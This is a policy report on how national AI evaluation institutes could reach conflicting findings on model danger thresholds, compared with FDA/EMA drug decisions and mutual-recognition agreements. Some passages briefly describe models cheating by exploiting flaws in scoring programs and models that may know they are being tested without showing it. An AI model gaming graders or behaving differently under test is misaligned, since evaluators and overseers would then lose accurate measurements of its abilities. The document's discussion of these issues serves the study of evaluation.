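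Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. An evaluator could count such a run as a failure because the model did not do the work, count it as a success because the model reached the goal, or leave it out. Suppose a developer had promised to pause when a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, about a week of work. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below that threshold at 11.3 hours but above it at 71 or 270 hours.

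How evaluators should count runs in which a model cheats depends on the danger they are testing for. A cheated run is poor evidence that a model can do a week of honest research. But it may be evidence that the model can break into computers, because a model that finds an unexpected way into the scoring program has found a security flaw. Two institutes that don't agree on how to count such runs before they test may each choose a reasonable rule and report opposite findings.

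### Which disagreements can shared protocols remove?

A shared protocol, which is an agreement on what to test, how to run the tests and how to score them, is most effective at reducing disagreements caused by differences in method. After the three institutes in the 2024 pilot aligned how they ran the maths test, the gap between their highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6. In the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, the members agreed on prompts in advance and used the same software, which sped up their review of the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

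But if every institute runs the same test, they all repeat any mistakes in it. All of them would have asked the model to open "encrypt.txt", and their agreement would have made the result look more reliable than it was. In the pilot, the teams noticed the problem with the maths scores only because they had worked separately and got different results. A good protocol could set common tasks and scoring rules but have each institute build its own version of the test. Singapore and South Korea did something similar in 2026 when they ran their 12 tasks in two implementations.

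Secrecy is another obstacle to repeating tests. UK AISI develops some of its challenges privately, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Other institutes could run those challenges only if UK AISI shared them, and each additional copy could leak.

Shared protocols can do less about access. They can specify which version of a model the institutes should test and whether its safeguards should be on, but the developer has to supply that version, and its home government may object. A better protocol would not have helped UK AISI when it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Timing can matter even when institutes have access. CAISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and they made no claims about other versions. A protocol could at least require each institute to publish what it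 tested, so that nobody mistakes results from the customer version for results from the version without refusals.

A protocol can reduce disagreements due to chance by requiring enough attempts and a margin of error with each score, but some will remain when a model is close to the threshold.

Institutes would still apply different standards of risk even if they all had the same scores. In a small example from the multilingual tests, one prompt tested whether a model would help violate copyright in works by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. Canada's evaluators pointed out that his copyright had expired there in 2016, so a response that counted as harmful in the test was lawful in Canada. US AISI and UK AISI also noted that ideas of acceptable use differ between their countries.

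The same problem arises with greater dangers. Two governments might agree that a model can break into 5% of hospital networks without help. One whose hospitals have modern systems and good backups might accept that risk for the model's benefits, while one whose hospitals have older systems might not. Drug regulators sometimes reach different decisions on the same evidence for similar reasons. Governments could negotiate a common standard and write it into a protocol, but choosing that standard is a political question that more testing would not settle.

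Institutes that disagree can look for the cause by first checking that they tested the same version of the model, then exchanging code and transcripts as the pilot teams did, and then repeating the test with more attempts. If they still reach different conclusions about whether the model has crossed the threshold, they probably disagree about how much danger is too much.

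## What does the international network of AI safety institutes do about differing findings?

The Network can help its members find out why their findings differ, but it has no procedure for deciding which finding counts. Its ten members have agreed on advice about how to run and report tests, but not on a shared threshold, a duty to share results with each other or a way to settle disputes. In October 2026 two members, the United Kingdom and Canada, announced plans to cooperate more closely, though neither promised to accept the other's findings.

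### From safety to measurement

The Network began at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where several governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, they wanted to promote "complementarity and interoperability" between their institutes. Cooperation "may include" joint research, shared resources and jointly developed tests. On 21 November 2024, representatives of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the Network. Its mission statement described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

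*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that the members also said they would share research, technical tools and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". That wording lets each institute decide what to withhold.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

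NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US government's CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests there.

### The February 2026 consensus statement

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the Network published on 13 February 2026. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and choose settings to suit its purpose. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, state the uncertainty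 and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

A reader of two such reports could often see why the institutes disagreed. For example, the institutes might have tested with different kinds of users in mind.

The members left five questions open: whether every test should start from a risk model (a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm), what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. The first question matters for thresholds because a score on a public benchmark does not show how dangerous a model is unless someone has connected the score to that danger.

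### The July 2026 best practice document

Five months later, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented more detailed advice. Its *Best Practice* (2026) is voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators, including private ones. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

The Network says evaluators who want to compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They don't always need the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little of what another can do. Evaluators trying to find the limit of a model's ability may adjust the prompt for each model, as long as they record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

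This adjustment is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, or as much of it as the test needs. Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators keep rewriting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, then report the score on those same questions. The prompt may work only on them. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The last column shows how to apply this advice to a test of 40 hacking tasks.

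| Set | Purpose | Suggested size | Example with 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying the model out by hand | 2 to 5 items | 3 |
| Tuning | Adjusting prompts and settings | 70–80% | 28 |
| Evaluation | Producing the final score | 20–30% | 9 |

Dividing the tasks makes scores less precise. With nine tasks instead of 40, the standard error for a score of about 45% roughly doubles, to about 17 percentage points. Two institutes that followed the advice on a small test would avoid inflated scores but would be more likely to disagree by chance. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more, so the solution is to use a larger test.

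The advice on record keeping is the most useful for institutes whose findings conflict. Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model received and produced, and of how any automated judge graded it. They should also record the model version, the company that ran it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, including whether safeguards were on. The company matters because providers can set different input length limits for the same model, or run it in a compressed form that performs worse. With these records, two institutes could trace the cause of a disagreement, as the teams in the 2024 pilot did. But the document does not require an institute to show its logs to another member.

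It also has no rule for scoring a run in which the model cheated, although it recommends ways to prevent and detect cheating. But its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on their approach before they collect data. Two institutes could use preregistration to set a common rule.

The document is less useful for danger thresholds because it leaves out agents, attempts to get around safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Evaluators need agent tests to judge a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it won't help two institutes that agree on a model's score but disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

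The Network names three open questions in the document. One is whether it is good practice to run cheaper versions of tests, which use less computing power. An institute with a small budget might run a cheaper version and miss an ability that a richer institute had found. Another is what evaluators should give up when they cannot afford to follow all the advice.

The third is how to measure a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks that show it, but a model that makes none may still be aware. Two institutes could get different results because one test looked more realistic, and have no reliable way to show that this was the cause.

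Members have since published their own posts on the questions from February. The Canadian institute's post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation and science department (ISED), recommends openness by default, except for details that could help an attacker. Evaluators could still send those details to trusted bodies such as Network members. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute advises evaluators to establish first what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. For a danger threshold, that would mean naming who will act on the finding, which the Network has not done.

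### What the Network lacks

The Network is not based on a treaty. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before its launch, described it as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. CSIS described its default method as consensus or opting in, which would let a member stay out of an unwelcome joint conclusion. The Network has since gained a coordinator, but its public statements do not describe a voting rule or a way to settle disputes.

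The lack of a shared threshold may be deliberate. Adan and colleagues argued that the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values more than evidence. CSIS suggested that countries could use a common scale and each choose its own level, as they do for the safety of cars and aircraft. This works less well for AI models than for cars, because a country can keep unsafe cars off its own roads but could still be attacked by someone using a model in another country.

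China is not a member of the Network, although it attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, but a Chinese evaluator that disputed them could not object as a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues proposed admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centres as observers or associates, since the US and its allies might not accept the Chinese government. China's government would still not have agreed to the evaluation methods under that arrangement.

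### How does the EU's power to enforce affect candour?

Most members can only advise. When CSIS compared their stated functions in 2024, only the EU had a regulatory role. South Korea's science ministry has since gained some power over developers, but the country's institute was set up inside a research organisation. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission, and can fine developers that don't answer its questions.

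This gives the other institutes a reason to be careful about what they tell the group. If UK AISI tested an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement and told the other members that it could break into hardened systems, the AI Office would learn of it too, and might demand documents or test the model itself. The developer could then give UK AISI less access next time. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to make voluntary agreements if they knew that results would be shared. Thurnherr concluded that the British and American institutes should not, by default, give the Network their test results before a model is released. If they follow that advice, the other members will usually hear of a dangerous finding too late to influence the release.

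The problem is smaller for models on sale in Europe, because the AI Office can demand information about them directly. It is greatest for unreleased models, where an early warning would be most useful.

The EU's presence also gives other governments a reason to take part. CSIS saw the Network as a chance for the United States to influence standards that the EU might apply to American companies. The best practice document notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the AI Office used the Network's methods to judge whether developers met that requirement, those voluntary methods would gain some legal weight in Europe.

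### The renewed UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada first agreed to work together on AI safety in May 2024. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* includes plans to share expertise and computing power and exchange staff. In July 2025 their institutes signed a $1 million partnership to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

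Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, a day after Britain's AI minister said that UK AISI was testing the latest models again. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities and testing methods, and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

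The partnership could achieve some things that the Network has not. Two allies with secure channels can exchange results that they would not share with all ten members of the Network, one of which is a regulator. If they tested the same model together, they could compare logs before either government took a public position. Common standards are also required for mutual recognition, under which each country would accept the other's test results.

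But the governments have announced only aims. The recognition they mention applies to security practices, and they have not said that Britain or Canada would act on the other's finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Both governments depend on other countries for most of the models they want to test. The Canadian institute has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, but the White House could ask American companies to withhold models from both institutes.

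Britain has a similar arrangement with Australia. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 memorandum on shared information, testing practice and possible staff exchanges. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If more countries sign such agreements, groups of allies may come to trust each other's findings without the Network adopting a rule.

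### Should agreement on methods come first?

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, argues that countries need a shared scientific basis before they can act together for long. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car. She wants governments to strengthen the Network and link it to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement published by the Government of the Netherlands, also supports cooperation, accepting that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

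The Network's first joint exercise is good evidence for resolving differences in testing methods before arguing about authority. Much of the gap between the institutes' maths scores came from how they ran the test, so governments that argued about authority first could end up in a diplomatic dispute over a software error.

The objection is that better methods do not give anyone the authority to decide. In Finlay's own comparison, engineers can design a crash test, but a government has to set the speed limit. In her other example, aviation, governments created an international agency and replaced differing national rules with a common framework, so they agreed on rules as well as measurements. The main disputes of 2026, such as the one over British access to Mythos 5.1, were also about power rather than methods.

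Putting methods first also takes time. The Network published its first best practice document 20 months after its launch. The document doesn't cover agents, which the Network plans to address next. Meanwhile, developers and their home governments still decide what happens to each new model.

Demanding that the Network rule on thresholds might drive out the United States, whose companies build most of the models in question. CAISI, the US institute, has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to obey a joint finding. As a smaller step, members could promise to share their logs with each other whenever two of them reach conflicting findings on the same model. Each government would still set its own threshold and make its own decision, but it would know what the other institute had seen.

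## What happens when the FDA and the EMA judge the same drug evidence differently?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can't overrule each other, so when they disagree about a drug, doctors can prescribe it in the US but not in Europe, or the reverse. The agencies agree about most of the drugs that both review, but in a few well-known cases they reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. AI institutes might do the same when judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

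A company needs permission to sell a new drug in the US or the EU, so it tests the drug in people and sends the results to the FDA and the EMA. The FDA makes the US decision itself. In the EU, an EMA committee weighs the benefits against the risks and recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision, according to Lau and Seifert's *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025). The Commission almost always follows the recommendation, so people often say the EMA approves drugs.

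### How often do the agencies disagree?

In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019), staff of the two agencies compared the outcomes of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% of them at first decision. After companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, agreement rose to 98%. Only two drugs still had different outcomes, the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, both of which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

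When the FDA and the EMA first disagreed on a drug, the FDA was usually the one to refuse it. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, counts eight drugs that the EMA approved and the FDA initially turned down, and one, the cancer drug Ninlaro, that the FDA approved and the EMA initially turned down. Part of this gap came from procedure. The EMA can pause a review while the company sends more data, whereas a company that the FDA turns down has to apply again. Most of the FDA's second-round approvals relied on additional data that the EMA had already received during its first review.

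According to the EMA, the agencies diverged most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had different clinical data. Companies often applied to the EMA later, when they had finished more trials or followed patients for longer, and the EMA was then more likely to give a standard approval or allow broader use. The FDA gave 12 of 25 cancer drugs accelerated approval, a faster route that leaves some uncertainty for later trials to settle, while the EMA used its comparable routes for 7.

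Endari, a sickle cell drug outside the study's sample, is an example of the first cause. The FDA approved it because patients taking it in a trial averaged fewer hospital visits for sickle cell crises than patients on a placebo. The EMA's committee judged that the main study had not shown a reduction in crises or hospital visits.

The high percentages say little about doubtful drugs, because agencies that approve most applications will agree often whatever they think of the rest. Suppose that one agency approves 98% of applications and the other 92%, and that each picks its refusals at random. They agree when both approve or both refuse:

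(0.98 × 0.92) + (0.02 × 0.08) = 0.903

Two agencies that each refused a few drugs at random could still agree on 90% of applications. Real reviewers don't choose at random, and Kashoki and colleagues found that the FDA and the EMA raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications. But if few AI models cross a danger threshold, two institutes could likewise agree about nearly every model and still disagree about most of the dangerous ones.

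The sample also includes only drugs that companies submitted to both agencies. Between 2013 and 2023, Lau and Seifert counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Not all of these one-sided approvals are disagreements, because the company may never have applied to the other agency or may still have been waiting for its decision. A study of decided applications can also miss real disagreements, because a company that expects a refusal may withdraw its application. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* examined 330 applications withdrawn from the EMA between 2006 and 2024. In 87% of them, the EMA's committee was not convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks.

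The two agencies agree less often when the evidence is early. Both run programmes that give promising drugs extra support during development, called Breakthrough Therapy in the United States and PRIME in the EU. Schneider (2022), in *Study*, reports that the agencies agreed on 93 of 151 requests to join both programmes, or 62%. *Considering Global Development*, the joint analysis behind these figures, found that the company had submitted different data in only seven of the 58 disagreements. The comparison with full approvals is imperfect, because some of the disagreements came from differences in the programmes' rules. Still, an AI institute testing an unreleased model also works with early evidence, so 62% may be a better guide than 91% to how often two institutes would agree.

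The gap may also be growing for rare-disease drugs. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) reports increasing differences between American and European outcomes. Some of these differences concern only whether a drug gets the special legal status for rare diseases, not whether it goes on sale.

### Expedited cancer approvals

Two agencies can approve the same drug for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) tracked 36 cancer treatments that the FDA was the first to approve, through its accelerated route, between 2019 and 2023. By the end of January 2025, the EMA had approved 28 of them, 20 through its own expedited route and 8 through the standard one. The study could not determine whether the EMA had refused the remaining eight, was still reviewing them, or had never received an application.

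Only one of the EMA's 28 approvals matched the FDA's in every respect Kim and colleagues compared. The EMA relied on the same main trials in 24 cases. In 21 of those 24, it used data with a different cut-off date, typically several months later than the FDA's. In 16, it based its decision on a different, often broader, group of patients. The agencies nearly always used the same primary endpoint, the main result a trial is designed to measure.

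Both agencies had thin evidence. Most of the trials had no comparison group and fewer than 200 patients, and most measured whether tumours shrank rather than how long patients lived. Some of the EMA's later cut-off dates reflect its longer reviews. The median EMA review took 419 days, including time spent waiting for the company, compared with 214 days for the FDA. Waiting gives an agency better evidence but delays patients' access to the drug.

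### Aducanumab and the choice of endpoint

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, ran two trials of similar design, with 1,647 and 1,638 participants, and stopped both early because an analysis of the combined results suggested they would fail. When analysts later analyzed each trial separately, patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not in the other.

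The FDA's outside advisers did not accept the successful trial as the main evidence for approval. The agency also concluded that the trial data could not convincingly show a clinical benefit on their own, according to *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, written by three FDA officials (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021). But the drug had clearly reduced amyloid in every trial that measured it. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval using that reduction as a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The law requires only that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Cavazzoni's *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit, and that the FDA could take steps to remove the drug from the market if the trial did not confirm it.

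The EMA recommended refusing approval in December 2021. According to the EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), nobody had established a link between reducing amyloid and improving patients' condition. The agencies agreed that the drug removed amyloid and that the two main trials conflicted, but they disagreed about whether removing amyloid was a good enough reason to expect a benefit.

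The two agencies also judged the side effects differently. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41% of patients on the drug and 10% of those on placebo. The FDA officials pointed out that about three-quarters of these cases caused no symptoms. The EMA doubted that doctors could monitor and manage the swelling and bleeds properly in ordinary practice.

According to EMA's *Aduhelm*, Biogen asked the EMA to re-examine its opinion, then withdrew the application in April 2022 after the committee indicated that the data would not be enough. In 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the follow-up trial before it had produced a result, so nobody found out whether the FDA's prediction was right.

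### Lecanemab and the size of the benefit

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, also removes amyloid, but its developers, Eisai and Biogen, had a clearly positive trial. It included 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease and measured their decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66. The drug slowed decline by 27%, although the difference was less than half a point.

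The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023, with a prominent warning about brain swelling and bleeding. A year later, the EMA recommended refusal. It considered the effect the trial had found too small to outweigh the risk of serious side effects.

Eisai asked for a re-examination, and in November 2024 the EMA reversed its refusal and recommended lecanemab for people with one copy or none of a gene variant called ApoE4. Side effects were more common in people with two copies. When the committee excluded them, the share of patients with brain swelling fell from 12.6% to 8.9%, while the benefit remained about the same. The European Commission authorised the drug in April 2025. The FDA still lets doctors treat people with two copies after warning them of the higher risk. A study that recorded only approvals and refusals would count lecanemab as an agreement, although the agencies disagree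 about people with two copies.

### Relyvrio and tolerance for uncertainty

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement and usually kills within a few years. Amylyx, a small American company, tested an ALS drug in CENTAUR, a mid-stage trial with 137 participants. The drug seemed to slow the disease, and a later analysis of the same participants suggested that it also helped them live longer. Amylyx called the drug Relyvrio in the United States and Albrioza in Canada and Europe.

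The FDA's advisers voted 6–4 against approval in March 2022. In September, the FDA took the unusual step of calling them back to look at essentially the same data. Before that meeting, FDA staff warned that the new analyses, including the one on survival, were not independent evidence that the drug worked. The advisers voted 7–2 in favour this time, after the company's chief executive promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed, according to Alzforum, a news site on neurological research.

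The FDA approved the drug that month and acknowledged a "degree of residual uncertainty". *Tolerating False Positives*, an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, describes the reasoning of Billy Dunn, who then headed the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn believed that for a disease like ALS, he should be more willing to approve a drug that turned out not to work than to reject one that worked.

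The EMA reviewed the same trial as the FDA but recommended refusal in June 2023, and confirmed its opinion after a re-examination in October. Medthority reported an Amylyx executive's complaint that the CENTAUR data had been good enough for the FDA and Health Canada. The EMA said the main study did not show convincingly that the drug slowed the disease.

Results from the larger trial, PHOENIX, came out in March 2024 and showed no significant benefit among its 664 participants. Amylyx withdrew the drug from the American and Canadian markets, as it had promised.

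The result supports the EMA's judgement of CENTAUR. It is weaker evidence against the FDA's policy, because an agency that accepts uncertain drugs for fatal diseases should expect some of them to fail. Testing the policy would require counting the patients it helped as well as those who took drugs that didn't work. The FDA also relied on Amylyx's promise to withdraw the drug if the later trial failed. Amylyx kept the promise, but a company with more to lose might not have.

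The FDA is sometimes the more cautious agency. Pink Sheet's *Three Rejections By The US FDA For Outlook’s Lytenava Despite EU Approval* describes an eye drug sold in the EU that the FDA has refused three times because it wants more confirmatory evidence.

### What brings the agencies closer together?

The agencies have worked more closely since 2003, when they first agreed to exchange confidential information. Reviewers can discuss a company's unpublished data and each other's concerns while both reviews are under way. They meet regularly in groups called clusters, which cover subjects such as cancer, rare diseases, vaccines and medicines for children. The EMA stresses that these groups do not make shared decisions. The agencies also accept each other's inspections of drug factories under a mutual recognition agreement, but each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

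A company planning a trial can seek parallel scientific advice, which lets it discuss the same questions, such as which endpoint to use, with both agencies at once. Each agency then gives its own advice. If both accept the plan, the company can run one trial for both markets. The agencies are then less likely to disagree later about what the trial should have measured, though they can still disagree about the results.

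The EMA credits cooperation for the high rate of agreement, but the size of the effect is unclear because the joint study had no comparison group of drugs that the agencies reviewed without talking to each other. Few companies seem to use the formal procedure. Of the 42 drugs that both agencies admitted to their support programmes, only one had received parallel advice, according to Schneider.

A company can challenge an EMA opinion by requesting a re-examination within 15 days. Different committee members lead the second review, which considers only the data available for the first. In the three cases above, re-examination changed the result for lecanemab, confirmed the refusal of Albrioza and ended in a withdrawal for aducanumab. The procedure settles disputes between companies and the EMA, and any resulting agreement with the FDA is incidental.

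### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The FDA and the EMA have exchanged confidential data for more than 20 years, and each still decides for itself, so a government can share test results without losing control of its own decision. CAISI and UK AISI could share transcripts and logs in the same way. A developer could also ask both institutes, before testing began, which tasks and scoring rules would count as evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. This would resemble the drug agencies' parallel scientific advice, and it could settle in advance some of the differences in method seen in the Network's joint exercises.

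Governments could also copy how each agency explains its refusals and approvals. Aducanumab's reduction of amyloid resembles a model's score on a hacking test, because both stand in for something people care about more. If two institutes disagreed about a model, the public would need to know whether they disputed the score or what it predicted. Dunn stated which mistake he would rather make for ALS, and the institutes could likewise state whether they would rather delay some harmless models or let some dangerous ones through.

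But drug companies and AI developers have different incentives. A drug company gives the FDA and the EMA its data because it cannot sell the drug without their approval. If the agencies fail to reach a decision, the drug stays off the market. AI developers face no such requirement in the United States, Britain or the EU, so a developer can release its model even if CAISI and UK AISI fail to reach a decision.

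Separate decisions are also easier to accept when the harm stays within a country's market, as it does for most drugs. Antibiotics are one exception, because overuse in one country can breed resistant bacteria that spread to others. The FDA's approval of Relyvrio did not expose patients in France to an ineffective drug, since French doctors could not prescribe it. A French ban on an AI model would not protect French hospitals in the same way if the model were on sale in the United States.

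AI evaluators also lack settled endpoints. The FDA and the EMA nearly always used the same primary endpoint for the cancer drugs that Kim and colleagues studied, and Alzheimer's researchers had a standard scale for decline. The agencies still disagreed about how large an effect was worth the risk. AI institutes have not agreed on how many hardened systems a model must break into before it counts as dangerous. Their judgements would also be harder to check afterwards. The PHOENIX trial tested whether Relyvrio worked, but nobody can run a trial to see whether releasing a model leads to a catastrophe. Later tests can show that an institute underestimated a model's abilities, but by then the developer may have published the weights.

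The comparison is weakest for a pause in training. When the EMA refused aducanumab, Biogen told the agency that the decision had no consequences for patients in clinical trials. The company lost European sales but could continue its research. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to halt development itself at the Critical level. A drug regulator can stop a clinical trial only in its own territory, and doctors elsewhere can continue theirs. If the American government wants a training run in Texas to continue and the EU wants it to stop, the developer cannot satisfy both by treating its American and European customers differently.

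## Could countries recognise each other's threshold findings?

The FDA and the EMA decide separately about each drug, but they rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Governments could begin similarly with AI models, accepting each other's test reports but deciding for themselves what the results mean. It would be harder to accept another country's finding that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold. Governments have no common threshold, do not audit each other's institutes, and have no general duty to exchange test records.

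### Four levels of recognition

A country can accept another country's work at four levels. The further down the table it goes, the less it decides for itself.

| What the country accepts | What it still does itself | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test data | Scores the data and draws every conclusion | Britain receives the logs of an American hacking test |
| A test report | Compares the result with its own threshold | Britain accepts that the model broke into 12 of 40 test systems |
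| A certificate against its own rules | Watches for problems afterwards | CAISI certifies whether the model has crossed Britain's threshold |
| Foreign rules as equivalent | Decides whether the foreign rules are still good enough | Britain treats a model that passes the American standard as passing its own |

Suppose Britain sets its threshold at 25% of the test systems and the United States at 40%. The model in the table broke into 30%. If Britain accepts only the test report, it concludes that the model has crossed the British threshold, while the United States concludes that the model has not crossed the American one. If Britain accepts certificates issued under British rules, CAISI has to apply the 25% threshold and certify that the model crossed it, even though the model is below the American threshold. If Britain accepts the American rules as equivalent, it treats the model as below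 the threshold.

A threshold finding combines a measurement with a standard. A country can accept the measurement without accepting the standard, so test reports are easier to recognise than threshold findings.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States covers conformity assessment, which means testing, inspection or certification to show that a product meets a stated requirement. It has annexes on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, drug factories and medical devices. Each side kept its own product rules but agreed to accept checks against them by approved bodies on the other side. Under the telecommunications annex, an approved laboratory in Texas could certify that a radio transmitter met European requirements, and European regulators had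 to recognise the certificate without retesting the transmitter.

Each government nominates laboratories on its own territory, and the other has 60 days to respond. A documented objection to a laboratory's competence keeps it off the list. The telecommunications annex also began with a 24-month trial period, during which regulators still evaluated the other side's test reports and had to answer within six weeks.

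Recognition under the agreement does not extend to third countries, so if the EU accepted Canadian test results under a separate treaty, the United States would not have to accept them.

Either side can challenge a listed laboratory in writing. A joint committee for the sector discusses the challenge and passes it to the main committee if it cannot settle it within 10 days. Each side has one vote on the main committee, and decisions must be unanimous. If the main committee reaches no decision within another 10 days, the challenger can have the laboratory suspended, so a deadlock temporarily favours the government that distrusts the evaluator.

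Regulators also keep the right to choose their own level of safety and to immediately remove a dangerous product from the market, as long as they explain why within 15 days. Either side can leave the agreement with six months' notice.

### Drug factory inspections

Countries do not always carry out the recognition agreements they sign. The EU and the United States never fully implemented their 1998 annex on drug factories, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). They replaced it in 2017 with a new annex, set out in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). Under the new annex, European authorities rely on the factual findings in an FDA report on a factory in Ohio, and the FDA relies on those in a French report on a factory in Lyon. Each side still decides whether the findings justify action against a drug.

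The FDA assessed the authority in each EU country separately, using seven criteria that included the legal power to inspect, ethical handling of conflicts of interest, sufficient resources, trained inspectors and the means to protect the public from bad drugs. Each authority had to submit an audit report, four inspection reports and the training files of the inspectors who wrote them, among other documents. The FDA recognised the last authority for human medicines, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. The annex could have lapsed four days later if assessments had remained unfinished.

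Recognised authorities must send an inspection report within 30 days of a request. Those in the EU are audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audits. Either side can reject a report, for instance because it contains serious inconsistencies, and can suspend recognition of an authority. Either side can also inspect a factory itself, although under the annex this is an exception.

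The two sides have extended the system slowly. The EMA reports that European authorities have been allowed since October 2025 to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other parts of the world, and that the FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026. The system still excludes human vaccines.

### IT security certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates against this standard, so a laboratory does not have to learn each buyer's rules. The arrangement had 33 members by December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The newest, Jordan and Belgium, joined as "certificate consuming" members, which accept certificates but do not issue them. A country that wants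 to issue certificates must first let experts from other members examine its certification body and observe its work, with periodic reassessments afterward.

The Common Criteria standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which reflect how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. Under the version of the recognition arrangement (CCRA) ratified in 2014, members recognise ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. They also recognise certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements that experts from several countries write for one type of product.

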